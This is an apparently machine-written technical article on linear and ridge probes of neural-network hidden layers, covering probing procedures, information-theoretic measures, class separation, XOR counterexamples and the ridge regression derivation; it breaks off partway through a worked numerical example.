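# Linear and ridge probes on hidden layers as a measure of how discriminative learned features are

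## What a probe on a hidden layer is and what its score is taken to show

A probe is a simple predictor that a researcher fits to the internal numbers of a trained neural network. If a probe can tell cats from dogs using only the numbers that an image network computes at its tenth layer, then those numbers contain information that distinguishes cats from dogs, in a form that a simple rule can use. Researchers use probes to follow how a network turns raw input into an answer, and to judge how *discriminative* a layer is, meaning how well its output separates inputs from different classes.

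### Layers, features and linear predictors

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, and outputs a new list. In an image classifier, the first list holds the colour values of the pixels and the last holds one score per class. Every layer before the last is a hidden layer. A layer's output for one input is a vector, whose entries are called activations, or features. A large language model produces thousands of activations at every layer for each fragment of text in its input.

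Training sets a network's weights by running the network on examples with known answers (the labels), measuring the error with a loss function, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating these steps many times is called gradient descent. In a frozen network, the weights stay fixed, whatever a researcher does with the features.

The standard probe is linear. For a feature vector $h$ it computes one score per class $c$,

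$$s_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c,$$

where $w_c$ holds one weight per feature and $b_c$ is a constant, and it predicts the class with the highest score. Take two features with the values 2 and −1. If "cat" has the weights 1 and 0.5 and the constant 0, its score is 1.5. If "dog" has the weights −1 and 1 and the constant 1, its score is −2, so the prediction is "cat". The boundary between any two classes is always flat: a line when there are two features, a plane when there are three, and the equivalent of a plane beyond that.

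Image classifiers usually end in a linear predictor of this kind, the network's own readout. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) describes the whole network's task as producing final features that such a predictor can use easily. A linear probe on layer ten therefore measures how far the network has progressed towards such features by that layer. A more powerful predictor, such as a deep network, could learn to recognise cats by itself, even from raw pixels, so its success would be little evidence about the layer. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) gives the same reason for restricting the predictor to a simple family, since the exercise would otherwise become trivial.

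Researchers fit linear probes in different ways. A logistic probe turns the scores into probabilities and minimises cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the probability of the correct class shrinks. Fitting it requires an iterative method such as gradient descent. A ridge probe minimises squared error plus a penalty on large weights, and has an exact formula for its solution. A linear support vector machine (SVM), common in older work, uses the flat boundary with the widest margin between classes.

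### The procedure

Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, applied the full probing routine to Gemma-4-12B, a language model that takes in raw sound as well as text. The model cuts a recording into 40-millisecond slices and passes each one through 48 layers. The team wanted to find the layer at which pitch, speech sounds, word beginnings and the speaker's identity each become readable.

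The first step is to run labelled inputs through the frozen network and store the features. The team used 4,620 recordings from TIMIT, a collection of spoken sentences annotated with the start and end of each speech sound. These yielded 357,008 slices, each with 49 vectors of 3,840 numbers, one from the input stage and one from each layer. Storing the features saves a lot of time because fitting a probe by gradient descent requires many passes over the data. With one image network, Alain and Bengio could process about 100 training images per second by running the network, and about 6,000 per second by reading saved features from a hard drive.

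A probe needs one vector per example, but networks often produce many. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that researchers probing language models either take the vector at one position, such as the last token (a word or piece of a word), or average over positions. Rahul and colleagues used single slices of a recording to probe for speech sounds and averaged over the whole recording to probe for speaker identity. In image networks, the early layers can be too large to probe in full. Some layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, output a few million numbers per image, so Alain and Bengio kept a fixed random subset of 1,000 for each probe.

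Rahul and colleagues rescaled every feature to zero mean and unit variance, then trained each probe for 1,000 steps of gradient descent. They used cross-entropy for categories and squared error with a small weight penalty for quantities such as pitch. The latter is close to the ridge objective, though they minimized it by gradient descent instead of using the closed-form solution. They used the same starting weights, examples and data split at every layer so that a difference between two scores would come from the features.

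A probe must be scored on examples that were not used to fit it. The probe for speech sounds distinguishes 57 classes, so it has 218,937 adjustable numbers (57 × 3,840 weights plus 57 constants), and it had at most 80,000 slices to learn from. A probe with that many adjustable numbers can score well on its training examples by memorising them. The team therefore split the data into five parts, fitted the probe on four and scored it on the fifth, rotating which part was held out. Where the task allowed it, no speaker appeared in both the training and scoring data. The team also computed the means and variances for rescaling from the training data alone.

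If the probe has a penalty strength to set, the data are usually split three ways. For example, *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), which compares networks trained on brain scans, fits its ridge probes on training data at ten penalty strengths between 0.0001 and 100,000. It then picks the best strength using a validation set and takes the score from a separate test set.

When a probe predicts categories, its score is often accuracy, the share of correct predictions. Rahul and colleagues mostly reported macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms within each class and then gives every class equal weight, however rare. When a probe predicts quantities, the usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as always guessing the mean, and negative for worse ones.

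Repeating this at each layer shows how the score changes with depth. For pitch, R² rose from −0.02 at the input stage to 0.93 at layer 4. For speech sounds, macro-F1 rose from 0.04 at the input stage to 0.646 at layer 11, then fell to 0.08 at the last layer. Always guessing the most common sound would have scored 0.003.

### Where the method came from

*Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks* (Montavon, Braun and Müller, 2011) graded networks layer by layer before the word "probe" was in use for this. It called a representation good if a model built on it can be both simple and accurate, and it measured the two together. At each layer, the researchers computed the similarity of every pair of inputs using a Gaussian kernel, which decreases with the distance between two feature vectors. They extracted the *d* directions along which the data varied most from the resulting table of similarities, then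 fitted a linear model to the data's coordinates along those directions. A small *d* forces the model to be simple. They plotted the error against *d* for each layer, and a lower curve means a better layer.

They tried this on 10,000 handwritten digits and 10,000 small greyscale photographs, with three kinds of network. Deeper layers gave lower error with fewer directions, but the layers where most of the improvement happened depended on the network. On the digits, a plain network with no built-in structure separated the classes mostly in its first layers, while a convolutional network, which is designed to use the spatial layout of images, did so mostly in its last layers. On the photographs, the plain network hardly separated the classes until its final layer.

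Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, dropped the kernel and asked how discriminative the features in each layer are, which is how the question is still put. They trained an eight-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They then kept only its first few layers and trained a linear SVM on the output to recognise objects in two other image collections, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256. Some Caltech images also occurred in ImageNet, so they removed those from the ImageNet training set and retrained the network.

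| Layers kept | Caltech-101 accuracy (30 training images per class) | Caltech-256 accuracy (60 per class) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| 4 | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 86.2% | 65.6% |
| 7 | 85.5% | 71.7% |

Zeiler and Fergus read this as a steady improvement with depth, and as support for the view that deeper layers "learn increasingly powerful features". On Caltech-101, the SVM did slightly better at layer 5 than at layer 7, but the difference was smaller than their reported margin of error. They also fitted a softmax classifier, another name for a logistic probe, to the same features. On Caltech-101, it reached 82.9% at layer 5, compared with 86.2% for the SVM, and the two were level at layer 7.

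Language researchers came to the same technique separately. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for words). Others soon did the same with the hidden layers of translation systems. Nobody had programmed grammar into these systems, so it was natural to ask how much they had learned. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internals of networks, say this work peaked between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of the information present in activations.

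The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio, who compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once without disturbing it. Unlike an ordinary thermometer, each probe has its own parameters, which the researcher must fit before using it to measure anything.

Alain and Bengio's best-known measurements are of ResNet-50, an image classifier built from 16 blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. They took a copy already trained on ImageNet, averaged each block's output over image positions, and fitted a linear probe to predict the 1,000 classes. A probe fitted directly to the pixels got 99% of the validation images wrong. The error was 94% after the first block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth, and 31% after the last. It rose only once, by one percentage point at the eighth block. The number of features left after averaging also grew,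 from 256 after the first block to 2,048 after the last. Alain and Bengio found the regularity surprising, since training directly pushes only the final layer to make the classes linearly separable. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the deeper ResNet152. Probe accuracy on 300 classes peaked only at the very end, though accuracy at distinguishing animals from objects levelled off around layer 124.

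Alain and Bengio also used probes to find a fault in a network. They deliberately built an oversized network for classifying handwritten digits, with 128 layers of 128 units, which was far too deep to train in the ordinary way. They then added a skip connection that carried the input past the first half of the network. The network now trained, and the loss fell with no sign of a problem. They expected the second half to become useful first, but did not know whether the first half would follow. Probes on every layer showed that the first half still carried no useful signal after 2,000 training steps. Its weights were not zero, but the network had learned to classify digits without it.

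### From a score to a claim about the network

In the skip-connection case, researchers used probes to answer a narrow question about one network. The claims researchers now base on probe scores are usually broader, such as "this layer has learned discriminative features", and inferring such a claim from a score takes four steps.

A probe's score is first taken to show how well the best possible linear predictor could do with a layer's features. The researcher has only one predictor, fitted in limited time to limited data, and uses its score in place of the best one's. Alain and Bengio state this assumption openly, taking their probes to "reflect the currently optimal thing that can be done with the features present". They justify it partly by noting that fitting a logistic probe is a convex problem, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. They add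 that a researcher who wants intuition about a network need not worry too much about how close the probe is to the optimum. The assumption looks even safer for a ridge probe, because one calculation gives the exact minimum of its objective.

Second, researchers take the best linear score as a measure of how discriminative the features are. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-III* (2026) describes probe accuracy as a measure of the class-discriminative information already present in the representation, and a rise in accuracy as a sign of greater linear separability. Yu and Park (2026), in *Norm or Direction?*, interpreted ridge probe scores the same way when they compared two image networks, MambaOut and VMamba. Each network's last block outputs one vector for every region of the image, and some of these vectors are much longer than others. To find out whether the long ones carry the class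 information, Yu and Park fitted ridge probes to the longest 5%, 10% and 20%. With MambaOut, the probe did best on the longest 5%, and they concluded that this network concentrates its class information in a few long vectors. With VMamba, the size of the selection made little difference, and they concluded that the information is spread across the image.

A probe's score describes the features as they are now. Calling them "learned" adds the claim that training made them discriminative, and that the same network with random weights would lack this property. According to Belinkov, researchers ordinarily say that a model has learned information relevant to a property if the probing classifier performs well. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, likewise presents probing as a way to tell whether a network has captured a given type of information.

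The fourth step is to compare scores, where a higher score is taken to mean a better layer or a better model. Much of the practical use of probes depends on this step. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) compares layers. It fits ridge probes that predict joint angles from the frozen features of image models, and for each model it selects the layer with the highest R² on held-out images. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025), which concerns the detection of dividing cells in tissue images, compares whole models. It treats linear probing as a standard benchmark whose score is meant to give an idea of how useful a model's features will be for new tasks.

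Many researchers go further and conclude that the network itself uses what the probe finds. Belinkov quotes 2018 work on language networks, which held that a linear probe reveals features the network relies on, whereas a more complex probe may infer features the network never uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) comes close to the same conclusion. It fits a logistic probe at each layer to sort 1,128 prompts by the level of thinking they call for, from simple recall upwards, and takes success at a layer to mean that later parts of the network can access this information.

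This rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations. If so, a weighted sum is the natural way for either a probe or a later layer to read out a concept. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found that a substantial part of the literature treats the hypothesis as a working assumption that justifies linear tools such as probes. Rahul and colleagues present their curves only as a map of where information is accessible in Gemma-4-12B, and leave it to future experiments to test whether the model uses any of it when it produces an answer.

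## What "discriminative" means: information, linear separability and class spread

People who call a layer's features discriminative may mean that the features contain enough information to determine the label, that a linear predictor can use that information, or that the features form tight, widely separated groups, one for each class. The same features can rate high on one of these properties and zero on another. The three are easy to confuse because linear scores and grouping both tend to improve with depth in a trained image classifier.

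### Mutual information

Entropy, written $H(Y)$, measures the uncertainty about a label $Y$ in bits. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 2 bits for four equally likely classes. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid h)$ is the average uncertainty left for someone who knows the features $h$. Mutual information is the difference between them:

$$I(Y;h) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid h).$$

The "someone" here is an ideal observer, who has unlimited computing power and knows the true probabilities of everything involved.

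For such an observer, depth never helps. A layer computes its output from the output of the layer before it, so anyone who has $h_l$, the features of layer $l$, can work out $h_{l+1}$ and everything it reveals about the label. This is the data processing inequality:

$$I(Y;h_{l+1}) \le I(Y;h_l).$$

Alain and Bengio illustrate the point with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of the bytes in the image file. The printout holds at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture would help someone decide quickly whether to run. The scores of their ResNet-50 probes rose with depth, while mutual information could only fall or stay level, so a linear probe's score cannot measure mutual information.

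The inequality applies to a layer's whole output. In a language model, each layer moves information between positions, so the vector at one position can gain information about a label from the others. Better results from a probe on single positions may therefore reflect added information as well as a change in how existing information is represented.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that mutual information is nevertheless what a probe ought to estimate. Suppose a probe $q$ assigns a probability to each label. Its average cross-entropy splits into two parts:

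$$H_q(Y \mid h) = H(Y \mid h) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big].$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so $H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid h)$ can never exceed the mutual information, and it approaches the mutual information as the probe improves. On this view, a researcher should always pick the best-performing probe, however complex, because restricting it to be linear only loosens the bound. Pimentel and colleagues answer the worry that a complex probe might learn the task by itself by arguing that, in terms of information, learning the task is no different from revealing what the features encode.

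Pimentel and colleagues then apply the argument to BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector that depends on the whole sentence. There are only countably many sentences but a continuum of possible vectors, so two sentences almost certainly never get the same vectors, and an ideal observer could recover the sentence from them. The data processing inequality then holds in both directions, and BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language, not of BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and suggest that researchers work out how to measure "ease of extraction" instead. The result seems to be a better argument against using mutual information to evaluate layers than against probing.

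Their own experiments support this. They probed for parts of speech in eleven languages, training 50 deep probes for each estimate and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss. Their baseline was fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In English, the uncertainty about the part of speech was 3.61 bits, of which 0.23 remained with BERT's vectors and 0.39 with fastText's. In Turkish, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. With ideal probes the Turkish result would be impossible, since BERT's vector determines which word it stands for. The researchers attributed it to the difficulty of approximating an ideal probe with finite training data, which means that even with the best of 50 deep probes, the estimates depend on what that kind of probe can extract.

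### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the learner into the definition. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the family of predictors that the observer may use. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach or approach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[h](Y)\big].$$

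Usable information is the amount by which the features reduce this uncertainty,

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h),$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the predictor sees no features. The family must include the option of ignoring the features, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. Linear predictors with a constant meet this condition, since their weights can all be zero.

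If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only the predictors that a logistic probe can express, usable information is the drop in cross-entropy that an ideal logistic probe would achieve. Xu and colleagues also prove that if the predictors output a bell curve of fixed width centred on a linear function of the features, usable information equals the best linear R² times the variance of the label. Logistic and least-squares probes thus estimate two different kinds of linear usable information. $\mathcal{V}$ can also limit the size of the weights, as it does when Xu and colleagues work out how fast estimates converge in the linear case. A ridge penalty also restrains the weights, so changing its strength in effect changes $\mathcal{V}$.

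Computation can increase usable information, and Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with any label, because an observer with unlimited computing power could convert one into the other. But for a family of ordinary text classifiers, the plain text contains a lot of usable information and the encrypted message almost none, because no classifier in the family can decrypt it.

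Hidden layers can help a linear probe in the same way. A linear probe on layer 10 is a nonlinear predictor on layer 9, because layer 10 applies a nonlinear function first. It can therefore succeed where every linear probe on layer 9 fails. A purely linear layer doesn't help this way, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the reverse case, where features have high mutual information with a label but little usable information about it, because they encode it in a highly nonlinear form. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) extends the idea from labels to whole datasets, arguing that, for an observer with limited computing power, computation can create structure worth learning.

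The definition still assumes that the observer can find the best member of the family, which takes unlimited data. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, drop that assumption and revise the 2020 argument. Their observer starts with prior beliefs, updates them on a finite set of examples, and is scored against the true distribution. Information measured this way can be negative. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but the observer has seen no data and believes they match with probability 2/3. The observer's expected loss on the first coin is 1 bit before seeing the second and about 1.085 bits after, so the second coin provides about −0.085 bits of information. As the data grow without limit, this quantity converges to usable information under fairly general conditions, and to mutual information if the family includes the true distribution.

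A held-out probe score behaves more like this third quantity than like the other two. It depends on the number of examples, and R² can be negative, as it was for pitch at the input stage of Gemma-4-12B. Pimentel and Cotterell found that with very few labelled examples, BERT's long vectors made less information available than a simple categorical baseline, because the probe overfitted.

### Class spread

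It is also possible to measure how discriminative features are without fitting a predictor at all. Let $\bar h_k$ be the mean feature vector of class $k$, which has $n_k$ of the $n$ examples, and let $\bar h$ be the overall mean. The between-class and within-class scatter are

$$S_b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k(\bar h_k - \bar h)(\bar h_k - \bar h)^\top, \qquad S_w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k\sum_i (h_{ki} - \bar h_k)(h_{ki} - \bar h_k)^\top.$$

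The matrix $S_b$ describes how far apart the class means are, and $S_w$ describes how widely examples vary around their own class mean. Along a direction $w$, the Fisher ratio is $w^\top S_b w \,/\, w^\top S_w w$, and linear discriminant analysis finds the directions that maximize it. For a single feature and two equally common classes with means −1 and 1 and a variance of 0.25 within each class, the ratio is 1/0.25 = 4.

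He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, turn the ratio upside down and combine all directions into one number,

$$D = \mathrm{Tr}(S_w S_b^{+}),$$

which they call separation fuzziness. The $+$ marks a pseudoinverse, needed because $S_b$ usually has no ordinary inverse. In image classifiers trained until they fit their training data, they found that each layer multiplies $D$ by roughly the same factor. For a 20-layer network trained on small pictures of clothing the factor was 0.818, so fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers. The pattern took around 100 passes through the data to appear. Before training, $D$ could even rise with depth. All of these values come from training examples, so they describe how a network arranges images it has already learned to classify.

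This looks like the steady improvement that linear probes show, but one can happen without the other. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) measured both in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, linear probe accuracy had nearly levelled off by about the eighth layer, but the class groups kept contracting towards their centres in later layers. A researcher who looked only at probe accuracy would conclude that those later layers add almost nothing, even though they reduce class spread a lot.

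Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, show why this can happen. They trained one network with eight nonlinear layers and another with three nonlinear layers followed by five linear ones. In both, linear probes on the early layers classified the training examples almost perfectly. The later layers then compressed the features into fewer directions and moved the classes apart, and the linear layers did so in much the same way as the nonlinear ones. Linear layers cannot make inseparable classes linearly separable, so they could only affect class spread. For networks made only of linear layers, they proved that within-class spread shrinks by a roughly constant factor per layer, while the angles between class means widen in roughly equal steps. The proof assumes that the classes are linearly separable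 from the start.

Researchers disagree about how evenly the layers contribute to class separation. Parker, Onal and Stengel (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found that almost all of the fall in within-class variance happens in the shallower layers, while the angles between class means keep growing with depth. This may be consistent with He and Su, because a factor of 0.818 per layer already removes more than half of the fuzziness in the first four layers. *Spring Block Theory of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* treats equal progress across layers as one of several regimes. The shallow or the deep layers may contribute more, depending on the training noise and the network's nonlinearity. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives separate factors for within-class and between-class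 variance. The within-class factor is slightly below one at every layer, and the between-class factor exceeds it by an amount that depends on the ratio of the targets' variance to that of the final features.

In the extreme case, called neural collapse, all examples of a class end up with almost the same features in the last layer. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) measured it with the same trace as He and Su, divided by the number of classes, and found that this value fell during training. How far it falls depends on the task. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that within-class variance is about a ten-thousandth of between-class variance for handwritten digits, but larger than between-class variance for a difficult subset of ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer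 Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse on two image and two text datasets at ordinary training lengths.

Less spread within classes is not always better. Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2023) warn in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation* that separating the classes too strongly can lead to overfitting. Variation within a class may also carry information about something other than the class. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) found that in most of the 14 language models it examined, 79–91% of the variance in the features occurs between different appearances of the same token. This variance reflects context, which the model needs to predict what comes next, but it counts as wide spread within a class if tokens are the classes.

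Scatter can also miss class structure altogether. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* studied Image GPT, which learns to generate images without class labels. The model's features never formed a separate cluster for each class, but in the middle of the network most of an image's nearest neighbours shared its class.

### Four points on which the measures disagree

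The measures can give different results even for a layer with just two features. In the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, each feature is −1 or 1, all four combinations are equally likely, and the class depends on whether the two values differ.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1x_2$ | Class | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | same | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | different | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | different | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | same | −1 |

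Before seeing the two features, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the class. Seeing both removes that uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum. Either feature alone gives no information about the class.

Now fit a linear score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ by least squares. Across the four points, $x_1$, $x_2$ and the constant are uncorrelated with each other and with $y$, so every cross term cancels and the mean squared error is

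$$1 + w_1^2 + w_2^2 + b^2.$$

The minimum is at zero weights and a zero constant. The ridge penalty is also smallest at zero weights, so the ridge probe has zero weights at every penalty strength and an R² of 0. Logistic regression also gives zero weights. Its loss at each point is $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$, a convex function of the margin $ys$, and the four margins average zero for any linear score, so the average loss is at least 1 bit, its value at zero weights. Linear usable information is therefore 0 under either definition.

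Yet some straight lines do better than chance. The score $s = 1 - x_1 - x_2$ is −1 at the first point, 1 at the second and third, and 3 at the last, so predicting "different" when the score is positive gets three of the four points right. No line gets all four right. For any linear score with intercept $b$, the scores of the two "same" points add up to $2b$, and so do the scores of the two "different" points. A perfect line would need the first sum to be negative and the second to be positive.

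The best linear accuracy is therefore 75%, while the ridge and logistic probes give every point a score of zero and can do no better than 50%. The line that reaches 75% has a higher loss than these probes because it gives the one point it misclassifies a large score with the wrong sign. Its mean squared error is 4 and its logistic loss is about 1.44 bits, compared with 1 and 1 bit for the probe with zero weights. A probe that exactly minimises its own loss can still be much less accurate than the best linear predictor.

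Class spread also shows no separation here. Both class means are at the origin, so the between-class scatter is zero, which makes the Fisher ratio zero in every direction. The separation fuzziness breaks down because the pseudoinverse of a zero matrix is zero, so the formula returns $D = 0$, the same value it would give for perfectly tight classes.

Suppose the next layer keeps both features and adds their product. The score $s = -x_1x_2$ now equals $y$ at every point.

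| Measure | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the class | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Best linear accuracy | 75% | 100% |
| Linear usable information (cross-entropy) | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Best linear R² | 0 | 1 |
| Distance between the class means | 0 | 2 |

The extra feature adds no information, because it is a function of the other two, but every other measure in the table improves from poor to good.

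### Is linear separability the right standard?

The main argument for a linear standard is that the network ends in a linear readout. If no linear boundary separates the classes in the last hidden layer, as in the XOR example, the network will misclassify some inputs, however much information the features contain. In a language model, a probe on the raw features gets slightly different input from the readout, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as a linear map applied after layer normalisation has rescaled each feature vector.

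The argument is much weaker for earlier layers. The output of layer 10 in a 50-layer network passes through more nonlinear layers, which can multiply features together or apply thresholds to them. Lee and colleagues make a related criticism of theoretical work on linear representations, whose guarantees cover only the last layer but are used by researchers to justify claims about intermediate layers. A linear probe at an intermediate layer measures how far the network has got towards a linearly readable answer, but later layers may be able to use features that score badly.

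A linear probe can score low even when the features determine the label completely, as the XOR features do: R² is zero even with unlimited data and an exact solution. Low accuracy is therefore not enough to conclude that the hidden state does not represent a property, as researchers quoted by Belinkov did, though one group added that the property might just not be encoded in a useful way.

Lee and colleagues describe a similar case in a real network, OthelloGPT, which was trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that tried to tell white stones from black ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The two labellings are related by the same product as in the XOR example. If "mine" is coded as 1 and "yours" as −1, and the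 player to move is coded as 1 for black and −1 for white, the product is 1 when the stone is black and −1 when it is white. The network represented the board linearly in terms of "mine" and "yours", but recovering the colours from that form requires a product, which a weighted sum cannot compute.

A linear probe can also miss information because of how it is arranged geometrically. Lee and colleagues cite a recurrent network that encodes a token's position in concentric shells. No flat boundary can separate an inner shell from one that surrounds it. Other models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which is often counted against the linear representation hypothesis because no single direction represents the order of the days. A linear probe with one output per day could still tell the seven points apart, so a departure from that hypothesis need not lower a probe's score.

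When a probe predicts a number, the choice of target can also lower its score. In *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, He and Su (2024) fitted a least-squares predictor of the next token's vocabulary index at every layer of models including GPT, Llama and Mamba. The share of variance left unexplained, $1 - R^2$, fell by a nearly constant factor per layer. For GPT-1, the factor was about 0.993, which leaves the unexplained share at the last of its 12 layers at roughly 93% of its first-layer value. But the index is largely arbitrary, and numbering the vocabulary differently would give different scores. The regularity across layers is interesting, but the level of $R^2$ is a poor measure of how much the model knows about the next word.

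### What nonlinear probes add

A probe with its own hidden layer can compute the product in the XOR example and classify all four points. More generally, a flexible probe can find information that a linear one misses, and it gives a tighter lower bound on mutual information. It is the right tool for checking whether a poor linear score reflects the form of the features. If a small nonlinear probe does well on held-out examples where a linear probe fails, the features contain the information. If both fail, the information may still be present, because a lower bound can't show that it is absent.

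With a more flexible probe, it is harder to tell whether the layer or the probe is responsible for a good score. A probe that solves XOR from $x_1$ and $x_2$ has done the multiplication itself, and it would score the same if the layer had supplied the product. With a flexible enough probe and enough data, every layer that preserves the information scores equally well, so the curve across layers is flat. A flexible probe can also memorise its training examples more easily, which control tasks and description length are meant to measure. It also has more settings to choose, which is why Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate.

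Belinkov reports that a few studies found higher scores with more complex probes but much the same ranking of representations. He also describes a proposal to report accuracy over a range of probe complexities, to show how much computation a probe needs to reach a given score.

In ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe predicted parts of speech better from the second layer than from the input layer, but a probe with one hidden layer did not. Some researchers took this as a reason to prefer the linear probe. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the linear result shows only that part-of-speech information may be more accessible in the second layer, not that the input layer lacks it. They are right about the information, but most people who ask how discriminative a layer is want to know how accessible its information is, and a linear probe measures that better.

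## The ridge probe and its exact solution

A ridge probe treats classification as regression. Each training example has a target of 1 for its own class and 0 for every other class. The probe's weights minimize the squared error on these targets plus a penalty on large weights. This objective is quadratic in the weights, so solving a set of linear equations gives its minimum without a training loop.

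In *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) use this probe to choose among the layers of pretrained networks. They fit it to each layer's features on a modest sample of labelled examples and use the remaining squared error as one of the quantities for ranking the layers. They describe the probe as a measure of the linear accessibility of class information, "independent of any specific classifier or loss". The claim of independence is too strong, because squared error has its own effects when there are three or more classes.

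### Derivation

Suppose there are $n$ training examples, $d$ features and $C$ classes. Subtract from each feature its mean over the training examples, and stack the resulting vectors as the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $X$. The targets form an $n \times C$ matrix $Y$ with a single 1 in each row, which researchers call one-hot coding. The unknowns are a $d \times C$ matrix of weights $W$, with one column per class, and a vector $b$ of $C$ constants. The objective is

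$$\|Y - \mathbf{1}b^\top - XW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The penalty does not apply to the constants.

Centring the features makes the constants easy to find. At the minimum, the errors for each class must add up to zero, and since every column of $X$ already adds up to zero, $b_c$ is the mean of column $c$ of $Y$. That is the share of training examples that belong to class $c$. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives

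$$-2X^\top(Y - \mathbf{1}b^\top - XW) + 2\lambda W = 0.$$

The constants drop out because $X^\top\mathbf{1} = 0$, which leaves

$$(X^\top X + \lambda I)\,W = X^\top Y, \qquad W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a new feature vector $h$, the score of class $c$ is $b_c + w_c \cdot (h - \bar h)$.

The inverse exists for every $\lambda > 0$ because $v^\top(X^\top X + \lambda I)v = \|Xv\|^2 + \lambda\|v\|^2 > 0$ for any nonzero vector $v$, so the matrix cannot send $v$ to zero. Without the penalty, the inverse does not exist if one feature is an exact linear combination of others, and it is unstable if one nearly is. Batra and colleagues consider the penalty essential for deep networks because most of the variation in a layer's features often lies along a few directions. The method is named for the "ridge"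 of λs added along the diagonal. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, credits the method to Hoerl and Kennard, who proposed it in 1970.

With two classes, one column of targets is enough. The formula is linear in $Y$, so subtracting the second column of $Y$ from the first also subtracts the second column of $W$ from the first. This gives a single regression on labels of +1 and −1, and the probe predicts the first class when the score is positive.

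Take four examples with the features (2, 0), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−2, 0) and the labels +1, +1, −1 and −1. The features and the labels both average zero, so the probe can do without a constant. The matrices are

$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^\top y = \begin{pmatrix} 6 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

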